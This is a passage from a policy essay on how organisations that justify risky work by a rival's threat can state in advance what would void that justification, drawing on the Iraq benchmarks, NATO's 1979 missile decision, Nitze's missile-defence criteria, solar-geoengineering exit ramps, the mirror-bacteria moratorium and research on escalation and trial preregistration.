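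Delay is a more serious problem. An army protecting civilians from a massacre can't stop while a parliament debates its new mission. Most research can pause for a month with little harm, though perhaps not if the rival is within weeks of success. The advance statement could therefore give the builder a short, fixed period to continue working while it makes the new argument. If the work is secret, it would make the argument to cleared reviewers. The work would have to stop if the argument hadn't been accepted by the end of that period.

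With that default, the reply succeeds. The default wouldn't necessarily have stopped the bomb, since many people would have thought ending the war with Japan was a serious enough aim. But somebody would have had to make that case, and scientists who had joined because of Germany could have decided whether they accepted it.

### Declarations of war and right intention

According to the text published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, the third Hague Convention of 1907 forbids its parties to start hostilities against one another without explicit warning. The warning must be either a declaration of war that gives reasons or an ultimatum that threatens war if its conditions aren't met. Japan and Russia had gone to war in 1904 without a declaration, which prompted calls for a written rule, according to the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. The convention came into force in 1910.

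An ultimatum is like an advance statement because it tells the other side what would remove the reason for attacking. But the convention doesn't require a state already at war to say what would make it stop. The purposes given in its preamble are to keep relations peaceful and to let neutral countries know that a war exists, not to hold a government to its reasons. The warning rule also applies only between parties to the convention, so it wouldn't cover a war against an armed group.

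The convention is therefore a precedent for requiring a builder to give its reasons before it starts, but only a weak one for requiring it to say what would later void them. A builder that does announce terms to a rival, such as stopping once inspectors confirm that the rival has stopped, takes on a further obligation to keep them. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, whom Moellendorf discusses, held that promises to an enemy are binding, partly because there could be no hope of peace without good faith.

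Right intention supports only the weak version of the duty to state, which is to have an answer when somebody asks. A state can't easily fight only for the sake of a cause if it has no idea what achieving that cause would involve, but it could have the right intention without telling anyone. If it does say that it is fighting only to expel an invader and will stop at the border, crossing the border is hard to reconcile with that intention.

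Even deciding what counts as victory can be difficult. A Boston Review essay describes how the new chief of Israel's armed forces planned a three-day "Victory Seminar" for his senior commanders in 2019, to clarify what victory should mean in the country's next war. It argues that when nobody has a clear idea of victory or defeat, leaders can easily mislead the public and voters can't judge whether a war should continue. This argument from democratic control also supports telling the public the conditions for ending a war.

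### How the conflict with al-Qaeda would end

In September 2001 President Bush told Congress that the war on terror would not end until every terrorist group of global reach had been "found, stopped, and defeated". In *The conflict against al Qaeda and its affiliates*, a speech at the Oxford Union, the Pentagon's general counsel, Jeh Johnson (2012), proposed a condition that the United States might be able to meet. He said that nobody should expect al-Qaeda to surrender or sign a treaty, and that the United States couldn't capture or kill every terrorist who claimed a connection with it.

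Johnson instead predicted a tipping point at which the United States would have killed or captured so many leaders and operatives that al-Qaeda was "no longer able to attempt or launch a strategic attack" against it. The organisation that Congress had in 2001 authorised the military to pursue would then be effectively destroyed. He declined to predict when this would happen, but said that the government should then stop calling its efforts an armed conflict and rely mainly on the police and intelligence services, with the military in reserve. It would also have to decide what to do with any prisoners it still held without a conviction, since the authority to detain people in war generally ends with the fighting.

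The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, called Johnson's speech a serious attempt at a difficult subject. It observed that people lacked good criteria for what would count as the end of the war, in addition to not knowing when it had come. Johnson supplied some criteria and tied them to a change in policy, which is more than most governments do during a war.

But his condition also covered al-Qaeda's affiliates. Under the government's definition, any organised armed group could become an "associated force" by joining al-Qaeda's fight against the United States or its coalition partners. The enemy could grow even as the original organisation shrank. A column in The Manila Times (2015) said al-Qaeda and other terrorist groups had spread in the nearly three years since the speech. Johnson was by then secretary of homeland security, and the column described his task as enlisting Americans for the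 next rounds. A builder whose condition covers a rival "and others like it" should expect the same difficulty.

Johnson's condition also covered only victory, and he didn't say what would show that the war was failing or had become disproportionate. He came close near the end of the speech, when he warned that the battle would be endless and hopeless if al-Qaeda could recruit people faster than the United States could kill or capture them. That would void the war's justification because the war would be unlikely to succeed, and intelligence agencies could at least try to estimate the two rates. But Johnson used the warning to argue for addressing the causes of recruitment, and did not say that the United States should stop fighting if it came true.

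### Eighteen benchmarks for Iraq

In 2007 Congress wrote 18 benchmarks for the Iraqi government into a law that funded the war. The benchmarks grew out of commitments that the Iraqi government had begun making in June 2006. They also bore directly on the reason the United States had sent more troops, which was to give Iraqi leaders time and space for political reconciliation. If the leaders weren't using that time, the strategy was less likely to succeed.

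Congress required the administration to report whether progress on the benchmarks was satisfactory, but it required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to report whether Iraq had met them. GAO's *Securing, Stabilizing, and Rebuilding Iraq* (2007) found that by 30 August Iraq had met three benchmarks, partially met four and failed to meet 11.

| Type of benchmark | Met | Partially met | Not met |
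|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative (8) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Security (9) | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Economic (1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Iraq had met two security benchmarks by setting up committees to support the Baghdad security plan and opening 32 of the 34 planned neighbourhood security stations. It had not disarmed the militias or passed laws on sharing oil revenue, and the number of army units able to operate independently had fallen since March. GAO couldn't tell whether sectarian violence had declined, partly because it is hard to determine a killer's motive.

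The State and Defense Departments disputed some of these findings. The opening statement at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing (2007) noted that GAO's verdict conflicted with other assessments offered in the preceding days. Government Executive, in *Independent study finds Iraq has failed to meet most goals* (2007), expected the report to begin a month of debate over the war.

American troops stayed in Iraq until December 2011. The law did not require them to leave if Iraq missed the benchmarks, and GAO advised Congress to balance the results against military progress, homeland security, foreign policy and other goals. One senator could cite the low score as evidence that the strategy had failed, and another could cite it as evidence that Iraq's leaders needed more time and therefore more American protection. Congress had obtained public conditions and an independent judge, both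 of which an advance statement needs, but had not said how many missed benchmarks would mean the troops should leave.

### The case against announcing

Congress had first passed a stricter war funding bill that spring, under which troops would have begun to withdraw by 1 October at the latest. Bush vetoed it. In *President Bush Rejects Artificial Deadline, Vetoes Iraq War Supplemental* (White House, 2007), he said that with a deadline, the terrorists would only have to "mark their calendars and gather their strength". He said it would also demoralise the Iraqi people and suggest that the United States didn't keep its commitments. In his formal message to Congress, Bush (2007) added that the bill unconstitutionally interfered with his powers as commander in chief.

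The point about calendars is a good objection to a date, which arrives whatever the enemy does. It is weaker against a condition such as Johnson's, because al-Qaeda couldn't lose its ability to attack just by waiting. Al-Qaeda could pretend to have lost that ability, but Johnson's proposal to keep military forces in reserve would limit what it gained. Bush himself gave a date when he said that nobody could assess the new strategy until at least the end of the summer, but he didn't say what result would count as failure.

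His worry about allies applies to conditions as well as dates. People who help a foreign army take great risks, and they may stop helping if they learn that its support could end. But if the army kept its conditions secret, they would still be taking those risks, with less warning. The constitutional objection is about who may set the conditions, so it would not prevent a president from announcing some himself, just as a company can publish its own conditions without accepting that outsiders may write them.

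The objection is strongest against conditions that the enemy can bring about by doing harm. If a government announces that it will withdraw after another 1,000 deaths, it tells the enemy how many people to kill. Fabre's and Moellendorf's arguments most clearly support a ceiling on total losses, but a belligerent has most reason to keep that condition secret. A rival can't normally cause accidents in a builder's laboratory without sabotaging it, so builders can usually publish a ceiling on accidents with less risk than a government would take by publishing one on casualties.

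## How to word a condition that can be met, with four programmes that tried

The Iraq benchmarks had someone to judge whether they were met, but no threshold for meeting them. A usable advance statement of what would void a justification has seven parts, and a programme that leaves one out can often continue after its justification has lapsed. The table fills in all seven for an imaginary state laboratory developing a weapon because a rival state may get one first.

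| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| What to observe | The rival's chance of having a working weapon within five years, estimated from satellite photographs, purchases of ore and the movements of its engineers |
| Threshold | A chance of 0.2 or less |
| Judge | Three reviewers with security clearance, whom the laboratory doesn't pay |
| Timing | Every six months, and within two weeks of any major report |
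| Missing evidence | If the reviewers can't make an estimate at two reviews running, the laboratory pauses |
| Consequence | The laboratory stops within 30 days, keeps its staff and designs for a year, then closes the project |
| Amendment | The laboratory may change the text only with the reviewers' consent and a dated explanation, and no change applies to evidence it already has |

A builder that distrusts invented probabilities can instead name the evidence that would meet the condition, such as inspectors' confirmation that the rival has dismantled its enrichment plant. It then needs another condition in case its original informant was lying. "Evidence that the rival has lost interest" would be too vague, because nobody could say which photographs or documents would count, or how many.

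Builders are most likely to forget to say what happens if evidence is missing. A builder that will stop only on proof that the threat is not real, which Frisch and Peierls warned would be hard to get, could even cut its intelligence budget and still feel justified in continuing. In the example, the laboratory loses its permission to work if nobody can find out whether the threat is real. A government that thinks a pause is too dangerous could let the work continue instead, but it should then say how long the work may go on without new evidence.

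The consequence has to be an action, because a builder that promises only a review can hold the review and change nothing. The rule on amendments lets the builder learn from experience, but prevents it from raising the standard of proof after reading an unwelcome report. Outside vetoes, forfeited deposits and similar devices can bind a builder to its statement, but only if the wording is clear enough for someone to tell when the builder has violated it.

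### Three reports and a threshold of 0.2

Given the earlier estimates of the harm the work does and the harm it prevents, a builder can't justify continuing once the rival's chance of success is 0.2 or less. Suppose the chance starts at 0.5. Three reports then arrive: a supplier has cancelled its contract with the rival, two senior engineers have left, and a test has failed. Each report is half as likely if the rival will succeed as if it will fail, for example 30% rather than 60%.

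Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability, each report halves the odds that the rival will succeed. The odds fall from 1:1 to 1:2, 1:4 and then 1:8, so the chance of success falls from 0.50 to 0.33, 0.20 and then 0.11.

A builder who has the threshold in writing stops after the second report. The threshold should be worded as "0.2 or less", because at exactly 0.20 the work prevents no more harm than it causes. If the wording were "below 0.2", the builder could wait for the third report.

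A builder that hasn't stated a threshold can dismiss all three reports. At a 0.33 chance of a hostile weapon, it can say that one in three is still alarming. At 0.20 it can say that one in five is no reason for complacency, and at 0.11 that nobody would board an aircraft with an 11% chance of crashing. These replies are all reasonable, but the builder is comparing the chance with zero instead of with the danger of its own work.

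A programme can also judge each report separately. Each report halves the odds, so any one of them, starting from even odds, lowers the chance only to 0.33. An official who starts from even odds each time can therefore truthfully write of all three reports that none is enough to stop the work. He could do the same with ten such reports, although together they would lower the chance to about one in a thousand. Even when the reports are counted in sequence, the later ones look weaker than they are, because the first lowers the chance by 17 percentage points, the second by 13 and the third by 9.

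The builder's one good objection is that the reports may not be independent. If the two engineers left because the test failed, their departure adds little evidence beyond the failure itself, and the chance after both reports is closer to 0.33 than to 0.20. The reviewers should therefore ask how surprising each report is, given the ones they already have.

Alarming reports count in the same way. A report that is twice as likely if the rival will succeed as if it will fail would raise the chance of success from 0.11 back to 0.20, and a second report of equal strength would raise it to 0.33. To avoid closing and reopening the laboratory every few months, the builder could set the threshold for restarting above the one for stopping, perhaps at 0.3.

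### Stopping too early and stopping too late

A builder can err by stopping when the rival would have succeeded, or by continuing when the rival would have failed. In the running example, building would prevent 40 units of harm from a successful rival, and the work itself would cause 8. The first error therefore adds a net 32 units of harm, and the second adds 8.

Since stopping too early is four times as bad, the builder should continue until the rival is four times as likely to fail as to succeed. That happens when the rival's chance of success is one in five, which is the same threshold of 0.2. If the chance is 0.33, the expected loss is 10.7 units from stopping and 5.3 from continuing. If it is 0.11, the expected loss is 3.6 units from stopping and 7.1 from continuing.

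The threshold of 0.2 therefore already accounts for the concern about stopping too early. An official who accepts the threshold and then asks for a margin of safety before stopping counts that concern twice.

Requiring more evidence before stopping makes the builder less likely to stop wrongly but more likely to continue wrongly. If it checks for two of the signs above and stops only if it finds both, it will stop wrongly in 9% of the cases where the rival was going to succeed, and continue wrongly in 64% of the cases where the rival was going to fail. If it checks for three signs and stops only if it finds all three, the figures are about 3% and 78%.

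Officials probably tend to stop too late, because stopping too early is the more visible mistake. If a government closes its laboratory and the rival then tests a weapon, the officials who closed it are easy to blame. But nobody may ever learn that a laboratory stayed open ten years longer than necessary if it had no accidents.

A pause can make stopping less frightening. Suppose a year's pause would do 3 units of harm if the rival is going to succeed, and a year's unnecessary work would do 2 if it isn't. The threshold for pausing is then a probability of 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 0.4, that the rival will succeed, and the first report is already enough to justify a pause. A builder could sensibly commit in writing to pause at 0.4 and close the project only at 0.2.

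### Four programmes compared

NATO's 1979 decision to deploy new missiles and the American missile defence plans of the 1980s both responded to a Soviet threat. The proposals to stop research on cloud brightening and mirror bacteria concern work that nobody justifies by pointing to a rival. People study cloud brightening because the climate is warming, and worked towards mirror bacteria out of curiosity and for possible uses. These proposals also had to describe in advance the evidence that should change a decision.

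| | NATO missiles, 1979 | US missile defence, 1985 | Cloud brightening, 2022 | Mirror bacteria, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to observe | Results of arms talks | Effectiveness, survivability and cost | Six scientific questions | Evidence about their danger |
| Threshold | None | Clear for cost only | Left for later discussion | "Compelling" evidence |
| Judge | NATO's own ministers | Not in the criteria | Scientists, policymakers and others | None named |
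| Timing | Twice-yearly meetings | Not in the criteria | Continual reassessment | Regular review of the rules |
| Missing evidence | Deployment goes ahead | No deployment | May end the research, but the limit is open | Nobody creates them |
| Consequence | Ministers examine their needs | Deployment becomes acceptable | All the research stops | Creation may become acceptable |

### NATO's missiles and the talks that might replace them

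On 12 December 1979, NATO's foreign and defence ministers, without France, decided to station 572 new American nuclear missiles in Europe, 108 of them Pershing IIs and 464 cruise missiles. They said their main reason was a growing Soviet force that directly threatened Western Europe, especially the SS-20, a mobile missile with several warheads (NATO, 1979). They also supported an American offer to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles, which is why people call the decision "double-track".

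The NATO ministers' condition was that the alliance's requirements would be "examined in the light of concrete results" from the talks. They could have met it by examining the requirements and still keeping all 572 missiles. They did restrict what could count as a result by requiring any limits to be equal for both sides and adequately verifiable. But they said only that success could "modify the scale" of what NATO needed, which suggests fewer missiles rather than none.

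Later summaries have made the condition firmer than it was. NATO's *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers in Brussels* (1979), a short entry on the alliance's website, gives the purpose of arms control as "to obviate the need for such deployments". According to an abstract that a German history archive prints above the text from NATO, deployment would start in 1983 unless the Soviet Union had stopped deploying SS-20s by then. That would have been a much better advance statement, but neither the date nor the test is in the communiqué.

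President Reagan set a threshold in November 1981 by offering to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and the two older types of missile they were replacing. Anyone could now tell whether the Soviet Union had met the condition, and it had not. According to *NATO Double-Track Decision*, talks opened on 30 November 1981 but reached no conclusion. The West German parliament approved the deployment in 1983, and the Soviet Union broke off the negotiations.

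The disagreement was partly about what belonged in the comparison. The Soviet Union wanted compensation for British and French nuclear forces, and later tied a missile agreement to limits on American missile defence. According to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Mikhail Gorbachev dropped the first demand in January 1986 and the second early in 1987. That December the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, agreeing to destroy all their ground-launched missiles of that range.

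The Soviet Union removed the missiles that had justified the American deployment, and the United States removed its own. An advance statement is meant to produce this outcome, but it took eight years and a treaty that set both sides' limit at zero. It is hard to credit the 1979 wording with much of this, because by then the Soviet Union had a new leader with different aims.

NATO also had a reason to be vague. The ministers wanted the commitment to deploy partly as a foundation for serious negotiations, and a government bargaining with its missiles doesn't want to announce the smallest concession it would accept. But citizens living near the planned bases needed a precise condition to judge whether the missiles were still necessary.

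### Nitze's three criteria for missile defence

Paul Nitze, who had led the American side in the missile talks, later advised Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz on arms control. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a programme to develop a defence against nuclear missiles. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on Nitze's speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985 records his long-term aim that both superpowers move from nuclear weapons to non-nuclear defences and eventually eliminate nuclear weapons.

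In that speech, according to *The Strategic Concept*, Nitze also set three criteria for missile defences. They had to be effective, able to survive, and "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding to the defence had to cost the United States less than adding to the attack cost the Soviet Union. If the Soviets could add a warhead for $10 million and stopping it cost the Americans $15 million, the Soviets could overwhelm the defence by buying more warheads. If stopping it cost $6 million, they would be wasting their money.

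This is the clearest threshold in any of the four programmes, because the defence passes or fails depending on which side's cost is higher. It also follows from the reason for building the defence, since one that the enemy can cheaply overwhelm prevents little of the harm it was meant to stop.

The cost threshold was clear, but it didn't settle the dispute because the three criteria didn't determine whose estimate should count. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that most Soviet countermeasures would cost more, and probably be less effective, than critics of SDI alleged. It also reported a Soviet estimate that a highly efficient set of countermeasures would cost only 1 to 2% as much as the American system. Both estimates came from people with a stake in the answer.

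Supporters of SDI suspected that Nitze never meant the criteria to be met. Daniel Graham, a retired general who campaigned for missile defence, said Nitze had "put in" the criteria "to kill" the programme's prospects. General William Burns, who had served under Nitze in the missile talks, answered that they would kill only an early and imprudent deployment, when nobody knew what the country would be deploying or whether it would work.

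Burns has a stronger argument than Graham, at least on cost. Graham's charge would be serious if no defence could ever have passed, since an impossible condition amounts to a ban. But the relative costs could change as technology did, and the Heritage Foundation thought they already favoured defence. The word "effective" is a bigger problem, because without a number a critic could always ask for a better defence.

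The criteria also applied only to deployment. Nitze wanted the research to continue, and he hoped new technology would make his plan possible. Separating research from deployment makes sense for a missile shield, since much of the danger came from how the Soviets might react if they saw one being built. It would be less useful for a laboratory whose organism could escape during the research.

Reagan's own position was less clear. In a note dictated a week after the speech and since published by the State Department, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam described SDI and deep cuts in nuclear weapons as "articles of faith with the President". In July 1986 Reagan wrote to Gorbachev proposing five years of research and testing. Under his proposal, if the two sides couldn't agree on sharing defences within two more years, either could deploy them after six months' notice. In the biography's account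 of this letter, deployment depends on dates and notice periods, with no mention of whether the defence would have to pass Nitze's tests.

By 1987, some officials wanted to start deploying in phases before the full system was ready. Nitze "found no persuasive evidence" that deployment of a worthwhile system could begin by 1994. According to *No Retirement, 1989–2004*, the biography's next chapter, at the end of the decade he still insisted on survivability and cost-effectiveness at the margin, while supporting a robust research programme.

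The United States never deployed the shield that Reagan had imagined. The criteria gave Nitze a consistent argument against rushing, but it is hard to tell whether they stopped anything, because SDI had no workable system in 1985 and new limits on federal spending soon made any large programme harder to pay for. The government never had to decide whether to deploy a system that was ready but failed the cost test.

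### Exit ramps for solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting more sunlight back to space or letting more heat escape. The US National Academies' *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021) recommended a research programme with "exit ramps", meaning agreed criteria and procedures for ending the research. The expert committee justified the programme on the grounds of climate change. It came close to a rival-threat argument only when it noted that the knowledge could be urgently needed if someone deployed the technology without broad international cooperation.

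The committee worried that funders would keep renewing projects that made no real progress, because researchers and agencies come to expect renewal. It suggested three remedies. Funders could give projects a fixed term, with milestones that researchers have to meet to justify continuing. They could warn researchers that funding will end in a year unless they reach certain objectives. Or they could be required to close some existing projects every year, which would force them to choose. Whichever remedy they used, they should announce it before anyone applied.

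A fixed term handles missing evidence well, because funding ends unless someone shows that the project has met its milestone. An ordinary stopping condition instead requires someone to prove failure. The committee also sensibly preferred reviewers who oversee several kinds of research, since they can compare a weak project with better uses of the money. For a weapons laboratory, that would favour a body responsible for the whole defence budget over one that supervises only the weapon.

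But a committee can't find the right threshold through research alone. The National Academies acknowledged in their summary that research can't resolve differences in values, including differences over how much certainty people should require before making a decision.

Diamond, Gettelman and colleagues (2022), in *To assess marine cloud brightening's technical feasibility*, applied exit ramps to one kind of solar geoengineering. In marine cloud brightening, people would add salt particles to low clouds over the ocean so that they form more and smaller droplets and reflect more light. Diamond and colleagues listed six scientific checkpoints:

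- Engineers can make particles of the right size and deliver them to the clouds.
- The clouds don't respond in ways that substantially cancel the brightening, for example by evaporating.
- Enough suitable clouds exist, often enough, to affect global temperature.
- Instruments can detect the effect from space within a reasonable time.
- The salt and the change in sunlight don't do unacceptable harm to marine ecosystems or coastal communities.
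- Unacceptable effects elsewhere, such as less rain in the Amazon, are highly unlikely.

If brightening fails any one of these, research on all six stops. This rule is unusually firm, and it prevents a programme from using good results in one area, such as nozzle design, to offset a dangerous side effect. But the text allows an exception. If too few suitable clouds exist to cool the planet, a smaller programme might still continue to protect coral reefs. That may be sensible, but it is a new purpose, and the researchers would need to argue for it separately.

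Diamond and colleagues left the thresholds open, saying that scientists, policymakers and other affected people would have to discuss what level of harm or uncertainty should trigger an exit, and when that level had been reached. They were right not to decide alone how much loss of rain in another country is unacceptable. For the second checkpoint, though, a committee could already draft a condition such as "The programme ends if, in 30 outdoor tests completed by 2032, losses of cloud water cancel more than half of the brightening on average." These numbers are invented, and experts might want others, but people could argue about them before the tests instead of afterwards.

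The fourth checkpoint is harder to check because the effect of brightening may be so small that statistically reliable detection takes years or decades. Diamond and colleagues asked at what point such a long test becomes deployment. A condition is badly worded if checking it requires doing what it was supposed to control. The researchers could avoid this by limiting the size and length of each test and agreeing to count the checkpoint as failed if they can't get a result within those limits.

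In a 2026 paper, Sarah Doherty, Diamond and two colleagues discussed the scales of field studies and experiments for cloud brightening. SilverLining's *A Framework for Sunlight Reflection Field Research* summarises the paper. Agreed scales could help people notice when a test is turning into deployment, but agreeing on them doesn't by itself settle what result should end the research.

As with NATO's decision, a later account changed the terms. For Diamond and colleagues, taking an exit ramp meant stopping the whole research programme. In Brookhaven National Laboratory's later *Scientists Recommend System of Checkpoints to Help Guide Climate Engineering Research*, an exit ramp leads to "redirection or termination". A programme manager who wanted to continue would prefer the laboratory's version.

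### Mirror bacteria and the reversed burden

Life on Earth uses right-handed building blocks for DNA and left-handed ones for proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite of each. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that such bacteria could evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural predators. The 38 authors thought making one was at least a decade away. Some of them had held this as a long-term goal, and Adamala had worked towards creating mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

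"Confronting risks of mirror life" recommended that nobody create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that mirror life wouldn't pose extraordinary dangers. It asked governments not to permit research with that goal and funders not to pay for it. This condition specifies what would permit work that should otherwise not happen, whereas an exit ramp specifies what would stop research that is going ahead. If nobody ever produces the evidence, the recommendation against creating mirror organisms stands.

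Reversing the burden of proof makes sense when stopping by mistake would do little harm. Adamala and colleagues judged the benefits of mirror bacteria to be limited, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways. If mirror bacteria are harmless, forgoing them means losing a convenient way to make drugs. If they aren't, creating them could irreversibly damage whole ecosystems. In the weapons example, stopping too early was four times as bad as continuing for nothing, but here creating the organism by mistake is far worse than forgoing it by mistake.

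The condition is usefully precise because it applies even to bacteria with built-in safeguards, such as a need for a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature. Evolution or human error could defeat such a safeguard, and once a safe version existed, someone else could fairly easily engineer an unsafe one. A laboratory would therefore have to meet the condition by showing that mirror life itself is much less dangerous than Adamala and colleagues think, not by designing better safeguards.

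Researchers can obtain at least some of that evidence without making the organism, by studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which aren't alive and can't reproduce. Adamala and colleagues supported such studies as long as nobody produced mirror bacteria or their key precursors. But showing that isolated molecules are harmless wouldn't prove that a whole bacterium was safe, so it isn't clear that any permitted experiment could provide compelling enough evidence. If none could, the condition is in practice a permanent ban, which may be right but should be stated openly.

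A bigger weakness is that Adamala and colleagues named nobody to decide whether the evidence of safety was good enough. A company that wanted to make mirror bacteria could commission a study and call the result compelling. The researchers recommended regular reviews as science advanced, but only of the rules for preventing mirror life. They offered their text as a starting point for discussion, so it would be unfair to expect a finished procedure. One fix would be to require several national academies to agree, after a public review, that mirror bacteria couldn't survive outside a laboratory or overcome the immune systems of a stated range of species.

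The wording has since changed. An article in Think Global Health describes an appeal, signed by researchers, funders and policymakers, that nobody should create mirror life unless future research "convincingly demonstrates" that it wouldn't pose severe risks. The new version is stricter, because ruling out severe risks is harder than ruling out extraordinary dangers. Few people would object to that, but it shows how a condition can change when nobody has said which text is authoritative. The article also argues that scientists' restraint isn't enough and that governments must turn it into durable policy.

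A rival's programme is not a reason to make mirror bacteria in either version. Adamala and colleagues suggested research on detection and countermeasures in case efforts to prevent mirror life failed. They wanted it conducted openly and internationally to build trust, and said none of it would require anyone to make mirror bacteria. They also thought that countermeasures could protect only a fraction of what was at risk, and having mirror bacteria of one's own wouldn't protect anybody from someone else's. A government that later wanted to make them because a rival might do so would therefore have to explain how that would help.

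## Whether limits set in advance change what people do

American troops stayed in Iraq for four more years after the country missed most of the benchmarks that Congress had set. A builder might hope to do better by deciding for itself, before starting, what would make it stop. Experiments with business executives have tested something very close to this. The evidence from medicine, psychology and political forecasting is less direct, but it helps show what makes an advance commitment work.

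### Executives who wrote their own stopping rules

People often keep putting money or effort into something that is failing, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding et al., 1997) reports controlled experiments in which senior executives decided what to do about a new product whose launch had failed. The executives were strongly biased towards carrying on.

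The researchers then tested five ways of reducing the bias. In one, the executives committed at launch to decision rules they had specified themselves, which did not greatly reduce the bias. This method is close to an advance statement by a builder that also judges when its own conditions are met.

Executives might write rules so lenient that a failing product passes, in which case somebody else should set the threshold. They might also write strict rules and then disregard them. Somebody else then needs the power to stop the work, because the executives would ignore a stricter rule too. A builder could make either mistake. In the earlier worked example, the work was unjustified once the rival's chance of success fell to 0.2. A builder eager to begin could set the threshold at 0.02 instead, and follow that rule for years while doing more harm than it prevented.

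Better information did not greatly reduce the executives' bias either. A builder could therefore review its project as required, with good intelligence about the rival, and still continue for too long.

Early feedback on a project may affect how people respond to bad news later. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) ran a laboratory study in which people repeatedly decided how much money to spend on marketing a software product. At first, some got clear feedback and others got ambiguous feedback. Then everyone got bad news. Those who had started with ambiguous feedback escalated their spending, while those who had started with clear feedback didn't.

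Most builders are in the second position. They may spend years with photographs and agents' reports that fit more than one view of the rival, and then treat good evidence that the rival has given up as ambiguous too. Not everyone does, as Rotblat's departure shows.

The result fits Bowen's 1987 theory that people who persist may face a real dilemma about what the evidence means. If the theory is right, it is another reason to state in advance how much weight each kind of evidence will get.

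### Giving the decision to someone else

Whoever approved a project has the most to defend, so another remedy is to let someone else decide whether it continues. Dunegan and colleagues (1989) observed that such advice rested mainly on experiments with students, and tested it in a working organisation. They found conditional support for separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones, but no support for a second piece of advice, to reduce the risk of the project failing.

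This modestly supports having a builder's work reviewed by people who had no part in starting it, and it fits the argument that builders are poor judges of their own cause. But "conditional" support means that a new decision-maker can't be relied on to help in every case. For example, a minister who inherits a weapons programme may still fear being the one who closed it.

Making the original decision-makers answer for their choices would be simpler. People can be accountable for the outcome of a decision or for the process they used to reach it. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) tried to replicate a 1992 experiment by Simonson and Staw on how accountability affects escalation. They followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible but didn't find the original effects, so they ran a second experiment with stronger accountability. *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in FORRT's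 database of replications, lists the attempt as a failure. The replication tested accountability, not limits, but it is a reason to be wary of relying on any single experiment about escalation, including the one with executives.

The default, meaning what happens if nobody decides anything, may also matter. *Factors Affecting Entry into Psychological Traps* (Rubin, Brockner and colleagues, 1980) describes two experiments. In the first, people paid for each tick of a counter in the hope of winning cash, and could quit at any time. The researchers compared passive conditions, in which people kept spending unless they acted to stop, with active ones, in which they had to choose to continue. People became more deeply trapped under the passive conditions in the second experiment, but not in the first.

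Most large programmes continue passively, because staff and contracts stay in place until someone cancels them. The fixed terms that the National Academies suggested for solar geoengineering research would make continuing an active choice. These experiments offer only mixed evidence that this would help, but a fixed term adds little burden and requires someone to sign off on continuing.

### Heart trials before and after registration

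Medical researchers have made advance commitments on a much larger scale. A trial of a heart drug may measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and the width of the arteries. If the researchers can choose the main outcome after seeing the results, they have several chances to find an improvement. Preregistration is meant to prevent this by having researchers name the primary outcome, the one by which they will judge the treatment, before they have the results. They record it in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which grew out of a 1997 American law.

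*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 trials of drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) supported all the trials, each of which had direct costs of more than $500,000 a year. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered beforehand, while all 25 later ones had.

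| Effect on the primary outcome | Before 2000, unregistered | 2000 or later, registered |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

The share of trials reporting a benefit fell from 57% to 8%. Many other things changed in medicine around 2000, so the drop alone can't show that registration was the cause. Stronger evidence comes from the 25 registered trials, 12 of which found a significant improvement in some cardiovascular measure other than the one they had named in advance. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, those 12 trials (48%) could have announced a success, which is not far below the earlier 57%, though nobody knows how many would have done so.

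Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The share of trials using a placebo hardly changed, from 60% to 64%, which counts against the idea that later trials were harder to pass because they compared new drugs with effective treatments. Drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have produced more positive results, if anything. Improvements in ordinary heart care are harder to dismiss, because they leave less for a new treatment to add. The institute had also become directly involved in running nearly 80% of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin accept that their study can't establish a cause.

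Deaths are harder to redefine than most outcomes. Kaplan and Irvin pooled the trials and found no significant effect on deaths from all causes in either group. This suggests that the older treatments weren't simply better, although many of the early trials were too small to detect a change in deaths.

Even if registration caused the whole decline, it changed what researchers could claim, and no rule required anyone to stop prescribing a drug that had failed. Similarly, a builder would have to admit that its condition had been met. It wouldn't have to stop, but employees and legislators could act on the admission.

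Requiring registration doesn't guarantee it, either. *Registration of published randomized trials* (2018), a systematic review, combined eight studies of trials that began enrolling patients after 2005, by which time many major journals required registration. Of the 938 trials, 622 (66%) were registered. The heart trials all had the same funder, which had championed transparency, so they are probably a best case for registration.

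### Journals that promise to publish

A psychologist who preregisters a study still has to find a journal that will publish it, and journals prefer positive results. In 2013 some journals began to offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess the hypotheses and methods before the researchers collect any data. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results.

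Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% is implausible even without the comparison. Scheel points out in *Positive result rates in psychology*, a 2019 talk on an earlier version of the count, that psychology studies are notorious for low statistical power, which means they often miss real effects. If researchers reported all their results, they would report many more failures, even if most of their hypotheses were true.

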